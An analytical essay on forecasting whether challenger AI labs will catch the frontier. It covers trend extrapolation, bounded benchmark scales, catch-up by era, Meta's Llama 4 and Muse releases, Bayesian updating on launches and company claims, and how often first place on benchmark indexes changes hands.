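On the ECI, Anthropic was improving by 25 points a year, Z.ai by 16.2, OpenAI by 14.3 and Moonshot by 13.8. Moonshot was the slowest of these four even though it was the fastest Chinese lab on the other index. Z.ai was gaining 1.9 points a year on OpenAI, so an 8-point gap between them would take more than four years to close. Anthropic's rate included scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. Without that model, the rate fell to 18.1, a drop larger than the challenger's advantage in the worked example above.

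One possible reason for the disagreement is that the Artificial Analysis index has a maximum of 100, while the ECI has no upper limit. Near the top of a bounded scale, the same gain in ability adds fewer points, and the leader reaches that range first. The next table shows two imaginary labs on a test scored from 0 to 100%. Both improve at the same steady pace along the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, and the challenger is always one year behind.

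| Year | Leader | Challenger | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 23 |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 23 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 15 |
| 3 | 95% | 88% | 7 |

From year 1 to year 3, the gap falls from 23 points to 7. A straight line through those figures reaches zero about 11 months later, although the challenger will still be a year behind.

The usual correction is the *logit transform*, which reverses the S-curve:

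logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the score as a fraction. It turns the leader's scores into 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the challenger's into −1, 0, 1 and 2, so the gap is 1 every year and the false crossing disappears. scaling01 used the same transform to convert Artificial Analysis scores into ECI scores. A straight-line conversion had rated both the weakest and the strongest models too high, and the transform cut the average error by 37%.

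The ceiling doesn't explain the crossing in late 2027, however. scaling01 had already fitted S-shaped curves to the Artificial Analysis scores. The top score at the time was 60. Under the logit formula, a small gain in ability adds 96% as many points at 60 as it does at 50, compared with 36% at 90. Some individual tests in the index were much closer to their ceilings, so the scores were probably compressed more than this. But when scaling01 applied the logit transform to the labs' histories, Moonshot and Z.ai still had higher peak rates of progress than the American labs.

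The choice of tests is a better explanation. scaling01 points out that the index's tests are well known and suit training that rewards a model for correct answers. Distillation may have contributed too. GLM-5.2's self-reported scores on many coding benchmarks were close to those of Claude Opus 4.8, but it only matched the older Opus 4.5 on simulated cyberattacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

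A logit transform wouldn't have helped Dborin either. A lag counted from actual models depends only on which model scores higher, which the transform doesn't change. Rates of improvement depend on the spacing between scores, which is more fragile and can change even when the ranking is stable. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the quality of AI models from 4,605 benchmark scores in order to track prices at constant quality. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the models' ranking, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the estimated rate of price decline by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a main estimate of 0.73.

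It is easier to forecast when a challenger will reach a fixed score than when it will catch a moving leader, because only one trend line is moving. scaling01's 90% range for when Z.ai will match Mythos Preview is still lopsided but has a finite upper limit, running from about ten weeks before the central date of 31 December 2026 to 16 weeks after it.

### Catching up by generation

SemiAnalysis reached a much more favorable conclusion for open-weight models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using a single trend line, because each benchmark is useful only for a certain period. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a closed lab makes an advance, and the other labs then work out how it was done and copy it.

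For each era, they chose leading closed and open-weight models and a few benchmarks typical of the time. They ran most of the tests themselves, scaled the results so that the best in the era was 100, and averaged them with equal weights. They then measured how long an open-weight model took to pass the first closed model of the era.

In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 scored 39.9. Llama 3.1 405B closed that gap in July 2024. In the second era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 caught up in May 2025, 8.5 months after OpenAI released o1-preview. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each generation, which implies about 17 months for the first.

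The halving rests on only three cases and depends on which models represent each era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the third set of benchmarks, and open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Opus 4.5 as the starting point because experts thought it was more reliable in practice. In the second era, the original DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3 on the ECI in January 2025, already above o1-preview's 135.2. By that measure, the second catch-up took 4.3 months, so the third was no faster.

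The closed labs also sped up. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second, and every 51 days in the third. In every era, the leaders made between two and three releases in the time open-weight models took to catch up.

More importantly, these are times to reach a fixed target that the leaders have already passed. An open-weight model can reach Opus 4.5's level in under five months while the newest closed models stay four months ahead, roughly the lead Epoch AI measured for 2026. Even if the time kept halving, it would fall to 2.4 months, then 1.2, and never reach zero. Interconnects, a newsletter that covers open models, describes them as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If that is right, there is no crossing date to forecast.

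Extending a straight line does have a weakness if progress comes in eras. If the gap widens with each new advance and then narrows, a line that starts near a peak and ends near a low point will always predict a crossing. Dborin's data also started with a wide gap and ended with a narrow one. Cloutier and colleagues are cautious for another reason. They still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 beats it on their set of benchmarks.

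### When the pace changes

The formula also assumes that both rates stay the same, and the acceleration of April 2024 broke that assumption. Epoch AI found the acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. In the best fit, the frontier gained 8.3 ECI points per year before the bend and 15.5 per year after it.

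A hypothetical challenger that was 8 points behind in early 2024 and improving by 12 points a year would have caught up in a little over two years if the leaders had kept improving at their old rate. At the leaders' new rate, it would have fallen 3.5 points further behind every year. A forecast based on the old rate would have been wrong even if it had estimated the challenger's progress perfectly.

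The timing and size of the change are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the new rate could be from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the data, two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalized the extra complexity. Epoch AI did not test a smooth acceleration, which could look much the same.

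A change of pace is also hard to notice soon after it starts. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and found that their method could usually detect it within two to three months. But in simulations without any change, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. When they applied it to the real data, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in 2024, just below their alarm threshold of 2. If a question closes in three months, a change of pace might not become clear before then.

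scaling01 counts one or two breaks in about five years, the first with reasoning models in 2024 and a more debatable one with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If breaks arrive every two or three years, a six-month forecast has roughly a one-in-five chance of running into one. That is a rough figure from very few cases, but a standard confidence band around a trend line leaves this risk out altogether.

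### Too few measurements for so exact a date

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers a third scale for a crossing forecast, METR's time horizon. Mozilla's fit puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones. The open-weight models' horizon doubles every 3.9 months, and the closed models' every 5.5 months. The gap is therefore 0.8 doublings and shrinks by about 0.9 doublings a year, so the formula gives a crossing after 11 months, in the summer of 2027.

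This date rests on very little data. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence on 62 AI models up to August 2026 and found that none of the 35 open-weight models had a score on the current version of METR's measure. Earlier METR data include a few open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but a doubling time estimated from so few models could easily be off by a month. If the open-weight models' doubling time were 4.9 months instead of 3.9, the crossing would move to about three years from now.

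Updating a test can also change the apparent rate of progress. Costa compared seven models scored on both the old and new versions of METR's measure. Progress was about 21% faster on the new version, so a horizon that doubled every six months on the old one would double every five months on the new one. The 95% range for the difference is 2% to 39%. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 models scored on both versions of a test.

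The choice of scale also matters. Costa compared six models scored on both MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Differences between models were 31% larger on MMLU-Pro when measured in raw percentages, but almost the same on both tests after a logit transform. MMLU-Pro also changed the questions and the number of answer options, so neither figure is simply correct.

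Forecasters who try to explain a trend by its causes have even less data. Only seven of the 62 models had both a training compute estimate and a METR score, and Costa found no compute estimate for any of the closed models released in 2026. Different forecasts also draw on the same evidence, since 52 of the audit's 71 measurements came from METR. If those scores share an error, forecasts that agree may all be wrong.

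Costa doesn't reject forecasting, but wants a forecast with a date to be precisely worded, show how far its sources overlap, and include a test of the method on past data. Dborin's forecast named an index and a date but didn't say what would happen if a new version came out, and Artificial Analysis replaced the index five weeks before the deadline. Costa writes that "the most precise part of many frontier-AI forecasts may be the date", and 3 December is a good example.

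### When a trend line is the best tool

Trend lines work best for the frontier because many labs contribute to it and no single delay matters much. If the frontier gains 13 to 18 ECI points a year, it should rise by 6.5 to 9 points in six months, unless the trend breaks. Few other numbers in a catch-up forecast have such a narrow range. For the same reason, trend lines work better for groups, such as all Chinese labs, than for one lab with four or five releases.

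A trend line can also show that a catch-up date is unlikely. To catch up in six months, a challenger that is 8 points behind must gain those 8 points plus the roughly 7 that the leaders will add. That is 30 points a year, about twice the frontier's rate. Meta gained about 20 points in a year between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark, one of the largest recent recoveries. A forecaster can therefore give such a challenger a low probability without knowing its exact rate, and should ask for unusual evidence before raising that probability.

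Forecasters should predict a crossing only if the challenger is improving faster than the leader by a margin that is large compared with its standard error. In the worked example, the margin is 5 points a year and its standard error is 4.2, which is too weak to support a date. If the margin were twice its standard error, the chance that the lines never cross would fall to about 2%, and the date would start to be informative. Few challengers have a record long enough for an estimate that precise, so for the rest it is safer to start by assuming a constant lag.

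## What one release shows about a lab's direction

Few challengers have released enough models for a useful trend line, so forecasters often have to judge a lab by its latest model. Meta has had one failure and several successes since April 2025. Its record is a good test of how much a single release should change a forecast.

### Llama 4 and the best of 27 variants

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised second place on Arena. It had earned that rank with an experimental version that it tuned for conversation and never released. The public version came 32nd. Fortune reported that Meta later admitted to using specialized, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores. According to *Life After Llama*, critics also alleged that benchmark answers had leaked into the training data. A Meta AI executive called the claim that Meta had trained on test sets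 "simply not true" (Weiss 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*).

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Arena before the Llama 4 launch. Arena let some labs test many variants and publish only the result they liked best. Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, and their scores differed by 17 points by chance.

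Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If all 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would average about 20 points above the variants' true level. In March 2026, an extra 20 points would have lifted OpenAI from fourth place on Arena to second.

The advantage disappears once new votes come in, an effect known as *regression to the mean*. If the variants really do differ, part of the advantage remains:

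expected new score = average + r × (best score − average)

Here r is the share of the variation between scores that reflects real differences. If the variants average 1,400, the best one scores 1,430, and r is 0.5, the best variant should score about 1,415 on new votes.

Maverick fell much too far for luck to be the main explanation. Voters were rating a different model, one built to please them. Such tuning can raise scores substantially. Singh and colleagues trained a model without Arena data, and it won about 24% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test designed to imitate Arena's votes. With Arena data as 70% of the training mix, the model won about 50%. This kind of advantage persists as new votes come in, but it may be worth little outside Arena. Forecasters should therefore rely on scores that outside testers measured on the version customers can use.

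### A year of work in one release

After Llama 4, Meta rebuilt its AI organization under Alexandr Wang and offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. On a January 2026 earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said that the first new models would be good but, more importantly, would show the "rapid trajectory" Meta was on. Meta released the first of them, Muse Spark, on 8 April.

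Artificial Analysis' launch article, *Muse Spark* (2026), began with "Meta is back!" It gave the model 52 points, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, and said that Muse Spark "essentially closes the gap" in a single release. VentureBeat called it a "return-to-form". Gizmodo's *Meta’s First AI Model From Its Superintelligence Lab Doesn’t Exactly Spark Joy* was less favorable, describing it as "catch-up instead of leapfrog".

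Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 shared first place with 57 points, so Meta was still five points behind. The gap was wider in coding, where Muse Spark scored 47 on a separate index and GPT-5.4 scored 57. It was wider still in *agentic* work, which means using tools to carry out a task over many steps. On GDPval-AA, a test of paid professional tasks with chess-style ratings, Muse Spark had 1,427 points and GPT-5.4 had 1,676. On the usual chess scale, GPT-5.4 would win about four out of five comparisons. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta acknowledged its weaknesses in coding and agentic work.

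The five-point gap lasted 15 days. On 23 April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 had taken the lead by three points, which left Meta about eight points behind.

The jump from 18 to 52 was also a poor predictor of Meta's later gains. Meta's next three releases added eight, three and four points. The first release after a long gap includes all the improvements the lab has accumulated, some of which a lab can make only once. The Decoder reported that Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Muse Spark also reasons before it answers, which Llama 4 did not do. OpenAI had introduced that method 19 months earlier.

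### The same releases on common scales

Artificial Analysis's headline scores for Meta's main releases in 2026 are 52, 51, 54, 61 and 44, but they aren't directly comparable because the firm kept changing its index. The 44, for Muse Wonder, comes from the version it launched two weeks after that model's release. Reading the scores as one series would give the false impression that Meta made no progress between April and July, surged in September and collapsed in October.

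The series can be rebuilt from the firm's later articles, which give rescored results for Meta's older models. The first three rows of the table use Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). Each row compares Meta with the leader on the day of Meta's release, using scores from the same version of the index.

| Index version | Meta's model | Meta's score | Leader's score | Gap |
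|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Muse Spark (8 April) | 43 | 51 or more (GPT-5.4 had 51) | 8 or more |
| 4.1 | Muse Spark 1.1 (9 July) | 51 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 9 |
| 4.1 | Muse Spark 1.2 (5 August) | 54 | 61 (Claude Opus 5) | 7 |
| 4.1.1 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 53 | 62 (Claude Fable 5) | 9 |
| 4.1.1 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 57 | 63 (Claude Opus 5) | 6 |
| 4.1.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 (2 September) | 61 | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 5 |
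| 4.3 | Muse Spark 1.3, partner version | 48 | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 5 |
| 4.3 | Muse Wonder Full (12 October) | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 2 |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.3, partner version | 37 | 55 at most | 18 at most |
| 5 | Muse Wonder (12 October) | 44 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 14 |

Each new Meta model beat the one before it on every version. Meta gained eight points between April and July, when it appeared to have made no progress, and seven in October, when it appeared to have fallen sharply.

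The April gap also looks larger on version 4.1 of the index, which gave more weight to agentic work, where Muse Spark was weak. On that version, the model was at least eight points behind at release. "Essentially closes the gap" was a fair summary of the overall score on the earlier version, which Artificial Analysis replaced ten weeks later.

The score for Muse Wonder Full, Meta's strongest model, comes from Chen's (2026) *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*. That score put Meta ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which had 53, and only two points behind the leader. But Muse Wonder Full was not among the eight models listed on Artificial Analysis' *Meta* page in early December.

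Muse Wonder Full's score on version 5 could fall anywhere in a wide range. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both the old version and the new one, while the partner version of Muse Spark 1.3 dropped from 48 to 37. Muse Wonder Full would score 56 if it held steady like Opus, and 45, barely more than the ordinary Muse Wonder, if it dropped as far as Muse Spark. It did better than any other model at answering questions about long documents, and version 5 halved the weight of that test, which suggests its score would drop at least a little.

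### Level and slope

A single release shows a lab's *level*, its score on one date. Estimating its *slope*, or rate of improvement, takes at least two releases from roughly the same team and methods. Llama 4 and Muse Spark don't meet that condition because Meta had replaced most of what produced Llama 4. Muse Spark alone therefore could not support Zuckerberg's claim of a "rapid trajectory."

Meta's later models improved quickly, gaining 11 points on version 4.1 in the four months from Muse Spark to Muse Spark 1.2. But the top score rose by as many as ten points over the same period, so Meta's gap to the leader hardly changed. Meta's first three months look weaker on Epoch AI's index, where Muse Spark 1.1 beat the original by less than two points.

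Between April and October, Meta gained roughly 23 points and the leaders at most 18, adding up the gains within each version up to 4.3. Points on different versions aren't worth exactly the same, but the totals give a fair idea of Meta's advantage, about five points in six months. By mid-October, Meta's gap to the leader had narrowed over four releases in a row, from nine points to six, five and then two. Such a run is much better evidence of a lab's direction than any single launch.

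It still would have led to a bad forecast. At a rate of five points in six months, Meta would have closed the remaining two-point gap before the end of December. Version 5 then put the ordinary Muse Wonder 14 points behind, and Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score by another seven points in November. The forecaster would have been right about Meta's rate of improvement on the old tests, but those tests had overstated its level.

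A lab's rank is an even worse guide to its direction. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among labs and Google seventh. By mid-November, Google was third with 60 points, and Meta's best listed model scored 44.

### Tests that a lab can see

After April, Meta improved most where Artificial Analysis had found it weakest. Muse Spark 1.2 gained 260 rating points on GDPval-AA, which had the largest weight in the index at 20%. It lost a point or two on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. A lab could produce this pattern either by fixing a real weakness or by tuning its model for the most heavily weighted test.

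A test of banking tasks contributed most to Muse Spark 1.3's gain on the index. The model's score on that test rose from 35% to 47%, and the test had a weight of 14%, so it accounted for about 1.7 of the four points the model gained overall. The tasks were public, and Artificial Analysis dropped the test from the index a week later.

Some of Muse Spark 1.1's gains came from declining to answer more often. The *hallucination rate* measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined. On a test of factual knowledge, this rate fell from 73% for the original model to 38% for Muse Spark 1.1, while accuracy fell from 45% to 41%. The index counts both measures, and by its weights the two changes together added about one of the model's eight new points. Users benefit from a model that makes up fewer facts, but a lab can't keep improving this way for long. Muse Spark 1.2 gained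 less from the same approach, and its accuracy fell to 38%.

Private tests help show whether a lab has tuned its model to public ones, and Meta did well on the first of them. When Artificial Analysis made more of its index private in September, Muse Spark 1.3 came fourth on the main addition, AA-Briefcase, which tests models on office projects. The model was still only five points behind on version 4.3 of the index.

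In version 5, the gap between Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra grew from five points to 20. More of the tests were private, so a wider gap would be expected if Meta had tuned for familiar ones. But version 5 also dropped GDPval-AA, on which Meta had worked hardest, and added a difficult coding test with a weight of 15%. Coding was already a known weakness. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had given Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 54 as a coding agent, against 62 for the two leaders. The data can't separate the effect of tuning from that of an ordinary weakness in hard coding tasks.

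Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published when the model launched, mentions complaints of "benchmaxxing", slang for training a model to do well on benchmarks. It plots scores on tasks that Meta had targeted late in training against scores on tasks that it had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would have predicted, and Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model.

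This is the right comparison, and every lab should publish one. But Meta chose both sets of tasks. The result also implies that Muse Spark 1.3 had generalized less well than its headline scores suggested. The seven-point gain on version 5 is independent evidence that Muse Wonder was a real improvement, but it doesn't show that the improvement was larger on unfamiliar tasks, because Artificial Analysis's older scores are for a different model, Muse Wonder Full.

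### How far a strong release should move a forecast

*Bayes' rule* turns these considerations into a number. It works with odds, so a probability of 15% becomes 15 to 85, or about 0.18. Take parity to mean coming within two months of the frontier on the ECI at some point in the next six months. Then

odds after the release = odds before × (chance of such a release if parity is coming / chance of such a release if it isn't)

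On 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark came out, a reasonable starting probability that Meta would catch up with the leaders was 15%. This is near the base rate for labs that have fallen at least nine months behind, and within the range for well-funded challengers.

The next step is to estimate how likely a strong first release would be in each case. If Meta was going to reach parity by October, the probability that it would have a strong model in April might be 80%. If it wasn't, the probability might still be 35%, because a rich lab with a year of accumulated work can manage one strong release without reaching parity. Mistral Large 2 and Grok 4 both came within four months of the frontier, but neither lab reached parity in the next six months. Both percentages are judgments that others may dispute.

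The strong release then multiplies the odds by 80/35, or about 2.3, raising them from 0.18 to 0.40. Meta's probability nearly doubles, from 15% to 29%, but Meta is still more likely than not to miss.

The known weaknesses lower the probability again. If 50% of labs about to reach parity would be weak in coding and agentic work at this stage, compared with 70% of other labs, that multiplies the odds by 50/70 and lowers the probability to 22%. The overall score already reflects some of this weakness, so a careful forecaster would make a smaller correction, to about 25%.

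The table varies the two most debatable inputs and leaves out the correction for coding and agentic work.

| Probability before the release | Strong release in 20% of failures | In 35% | In 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 20% | 13% |
| 15% | 41% | 29% | 19% |
| 25% | 57% | 43% | 31% |

Much of the disagreement over a launch is about which column applies. Forecasters who think only a lab on its way to the top could build such a model will use the left column, while those who think money and a year of preparation are enough will use the right. To raise the probability of parity from 15% to 60%, a forecaster would have to believe that labs that fail to reach parity produce such a release only about 9% of the time, which is hard to defend given the record of Mistral, xAI and others.

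On the Artificial Analysis index, Meta missed this test by four days. Muse Spark 1.3, its best model before the 8 October deadline, matched a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 85 days earlier. Muse Wonder Full, released on 12 October, was only 20 days behind Opus 5.5. An outcome this close is weak evidence of whether 25% was a good forecast, and the same test on the ECI could have come out differently.

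### What company statements are worth

The same rule applies to what a company says about itself. Suppose Meta would call a new model "frontier" 95% of the time if the description were accurate and 85% of the time if it weren't. The statement then multiplies the odds that the model is frontier by 1.1, which moves a probability of 15% to about 16%. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told the *Financial Times* in October that Meta had reached the frontier. A forecaster could safely have ignored that claim. The article also reports that the testing firm Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. That ranking deserves more weight because Meta doesn't decide it.

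More specific claims are more useful if read closely. In early July, *Uppgifter* (Stenlund, 2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Wang had told staff a model code-named Watermelon matched GPT-5.5 on several leading tests. Meta was training it with about ten times the computing power used for Muse Spark. The Swedish headline was that Meta had caught up with OpenAI.

The claim was about GPT-5.5, which was already ten weeks old, five points behind Claude Fable 5 on the index, and about to be replaced by GPT-5.6 as OpenAI's best public model. Meta had not yet released Watermelon, and by the time it launched the model as Muse Wonder, GPT-5.5 was almost six months old.

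Wang's claim was probably true, though. In August even the smaller Muse Spark 1.2 came within a point of GPT-5.5. The report was decent evidence that Meta's next big model would be good, but very weak evidence that Meta would be level with OpenAI when that model came out. A forecaster who hears that a lab has "matched" a rival needs to know which model it matched, how old that model is and when the public will get the new one.

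A lab's omissions are also informative. Weiss noted that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1, it compared the model with older ones from OpenAI and Anthropic but did not say how it did against their latest. A company ahead of its rivals' newest models would almost certainly have said so.

How a company ran its tests also matters. Meta reported 58% for Muse Spark on Humanity's Last Exam, using a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% in the ordinary reasoning mode. Both numbers can be right, but only the second is comparable with Artificial Analysis's scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

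A company's statements about its own models are most credible when they hurt the company. Meta had little reason to admit to weak coding and agentic results in April unless they were real, and outside tests showed the same weaknesses.

### After a disappointing release

The assumptions behind the Muse Spark example also determine how much a weak release should lower the forecast. If 80% of labs on their way to parity would release a strong model, 20% would release a weak one, compared with 65% of other labs. A weak release therefore multiplies the odds of parity by 20/65, which lowers a probability of 15% to about 5%.

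The possible changes to the forecast have to average out to zero, weighted by their probabilities. On these assumptions, the chance of a strong release was about 42% before the launch, so the forecast had a 42% chance of rising to 29% and a 58% chance of falling to 5%, which averages out to the original 15%. A forecaster who would raise the forecast after a strong release but not lower it after a weak one should have started with a higher number.

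The 20% allows for bad luck, unfinished models and poor measurements. Someone who had written xAI off after Grok 4.3's low score in April 2026 would have been proved wrong within four months, when Grok 4.6 came out.

A weak release is also better evidence about the near future than about the following year, because a lab with enough money can respond to it. After Llama 4, a 5% probability that Meta would catch up within six months would have been reasonable, since Meta released nothing better for a year. But the failure led Meta to replace its AI leadership and spend billions of dollars on starting again. Eighteen months after Llama 4, Muse Wonder Full was two points behind the leader on the index then in use. For an eighteen-month forecast, the size of Meta's budget and its willingness to start over would have been more useful evidence than Llama 4's score.

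## Why short deadlines are hard

Meta had eighteen months after Llama 4 to replace its team and try again. Most catch-up questions allow only a few weeks or months. A lab may not release anything in that time, so the answer depends more on release dates than on ability.

The chance that a challenger leads on a given day is the product of three probabilities, where "good enough" means better than the top score when the question opened:

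P(challenger leads at the deadline) = P(release in time) × P(good enough, given the release) × P(no rival ahead, given both)

There is more past data on the last factor than on the other two, because leading models lose first place so often.

### How often first place changes

According to The Decoder, a model that took first place on the ECI after GPT-4 typically kept it for about seven weeks. Suppose the hazard rate is constant, so that a leading model is equally likely to lose its place in any week. Half of all leads then survive seven weeks and a quarter survive fourteen, and

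chance of a new leading model within t weeks = 1 − (1/2)^(t/7)

This gives 33% for four weeks and 72% for thirteen.

The formula assumes that the future will resemble the period from February 2024 to June 2026. It also counts every new top score, however small the difference, and every case in which a lab replaces its own model.

The constant hazard rate is the weakest assumption. It implies that about 24% of leads, or four of the 17, should last more than 100 days, but none did. Counting changes also gives higher figures than using the median. Sixteen leads ended in about 120 weeks, or one every seven and a half weeks, which implies a 41% chance of a change within four weeks and 82% within thirteen. The risk probably rises as the leading model ages and rival labs finish their next models, so a forecaster should use a higher figure for a two-month-old leader than for one released yesterday.

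The leading model often changes without a challenger taking the lead. Between 9 June and 27 October 2026, first place on the Artificial Analysis index passed from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, then to Fable 5.1, then to Opus 5.5. That is about one change every seven weeks, as the formula would predict, but all four models are Anthropic's. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place for two weeks in September, and no other company's model reached first place.

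The lead passes from one company to another less often. On the ECI, seven company leads ended in the 838 days to mid-June, or one every 17 weeks. The last row of the table uses a one-in-ten chance that a particular challenger takes the lead at each of these changes. That is high for a lab that has never led, since OpenAI, Anthropic or Google took the lead in all eight changes on record.

| Event | Within 4 weeks | Within 13 weeks |
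|---|---|---|
| A new model takes first place | 33% | 72% |
| A different company takes first place | 21% | 53% |
| One particular challenger takes first place (assumed share of 1 in 10) | 2% | 7% |

On these numbers, a challenger has about a one-in-40 chance of leading within a month. Someone who hears that "the lead changes every seven weeks" might put the chance at one in three.

### One challenger, three deadlines

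If a challenger is a few points behind and releases a major model every five months, an outsider who doesn't know where the lab is in its cycle should put the chance of a release at 20% within one month and 60% within three. All the inputs in the next table are assumptions. The chances that no rival is ahead are slightly higher than the hazard formula gives, because a rival can set a new record and still fall short of the challenger's new model.

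| Assumed probability | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The challenger releases a new model | 20% | 60% | 99% |
| Its best new model beats today's top score | 35% | 40% | 90% |
| No rival is ahead at the deadline | 70% | 40% | 12% |
| Product: the challenger leads at the deadline | 5% | 10% | 11% |

With one month to go, the release date is the most useful thing to know. If the lab confirms a launch for next week, the probability that it catches up by the deadline rises from 5% to about 25%. If a reliable leak shows that the model beats today's best score but gives no date, the probability rises only to 14%. If the launch is two days after the deadline, the probability is zero, however good the model is.

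Over twelve months, the release date hardly matters because the lab will almost certainly release something. Beating today's score also matters little, because the leaders will have passed it by then. The result depends almost entirely on whether the challenger improves faster than its rivals, so doubling the estimated chance of that from 12% to 24% would double the estimated chance of catching up.

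The probability barely rises between three and twelve months because the question is about who leads *on* the deadline. It would keep growing if the question were about leading *at any time before* the deadline. For example, if a challenger has a 5% chance each month of taking the lead, the chance that it does so at least once is 14% over three months and 46% over twelve.

### Launches come in bunches

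The table multiplies its inputs as if they were independent, but they aren't. Suppose half of all months are busy and half are quiet. In a busy month, the challenger has a 35% chance of a release and a 50% chance that no rival is ahead at the end of the month. In a quiet month, the figures are 5% and 90%. The averages are 20% and 70%, as in the first column of the table, and multiplying them gives a 14% chance of a release with no rival ahead. The correct figure is 11%, because the challenger's releases mostly fall in months when its rivals are releasing too. Using 11% instead of 14% lowers the one-month forecast from 5% to just under 4%.

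Labs often release flagship models close together. Four came out in the 25 days from 17 November to 11 December 2025: xAI's Grok 4.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Google took first place on the ECI on 18 November and lost it on 11 December. Moving the deadline for "Will Google lead?" from 10 December to 12 December would have changed the resolution from Yes to No.

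Claude Fable 5 stayed first on the Artificial Analysis index after the four launches within eight days in July 2026, but its lead shrank from four points to one, the firm reported. Late September was busier. The firm's list of articles shows Grok 4.7 on the 21st, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on the 22nd, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the 28th, GPT-6.1 Sol on the 29th and Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th.

Some of this bunching could be chance. If five labs each release four major models a year at random, any given 25-day period has about a 5% chance of containing four or more releases. Over a year, at least one such period is more likely than not. Four launches in eight days are much harder to explain by chance, since the probability for any given eight days is about 0.1%. Labs may be reacting to one another, or the same events may be delaying all their releases until about the same time.

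Government vetting is one possible common cause. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release. Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, and OpenAI said it was pausing development of some of them. Siegler wrote on 19 August that the frontier looked almost paused. Fable 5.1 came out 13 days later and Astra two days after that, so a forecast that the leaders would release nothing new before October would have been wrong.

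A rule requiring models to be vetted before release would matter most for short deadlines. If every model had to go through a 30-day review, a challenger that had not yet submitted its model could not release it within a month, but its chances of releasing it within a year would hardly change. The effect on the gap between the challenger and the leaders is less clear. A rule that covered only the most capable models would delay the leaders first, which would help a challenger until its own models became capable enough to need a review.

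Quality and timing also affect each other inside a lab. If a lab waits to release a model until it does well in internal tests, the release is evidence that the model is good. But a lab that has publicly promised a date may release a model before it is ready. Labs differ in this, so a forecaster should look at how the lab has handled earlier launches.

### Forgetting how long the window is

People often give nearly the same probability for a short window as for a long one. *Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, describes the best-known evidence. In 2012, during the Syrian civil war, researchers asked one group of forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime was to fall within three months, and another group how likely it was to fall within six. Ordinary forecasters averaged 40% for three months and 41% for six. "Superforecasters",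 the best performers in a large forecasting tournament, averaged 15% and 24%.

With a constant hazard rate, a 40% chance over three months implies 64% over six, and a 15% chance implies 28%. The superforecasters were therefore close to consistent, while the ordinary forecasters had almost ignored the deadline. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted this. People weigh the arguments for and against the regime's survival, which are the same for both periods, and report the result as a probability. The regime did not fall until December 2024.

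This is a single political question, and its hazard rate didn't have to be constant, but forecasters can easily make the same mistake about whether a lab will catch up. Someone who has just seen a chart of xAI's rapid progress will find it easy to answer "Is xAI catching up?" and may give that answer to "Will xAI lead on 15 September?" One way to notice the mistake is to make a second forecast with twice as much time. If the question is whether something will happen at any time before the deadline, and the two probabilities are almost the same, at least one of them is probably wrong.

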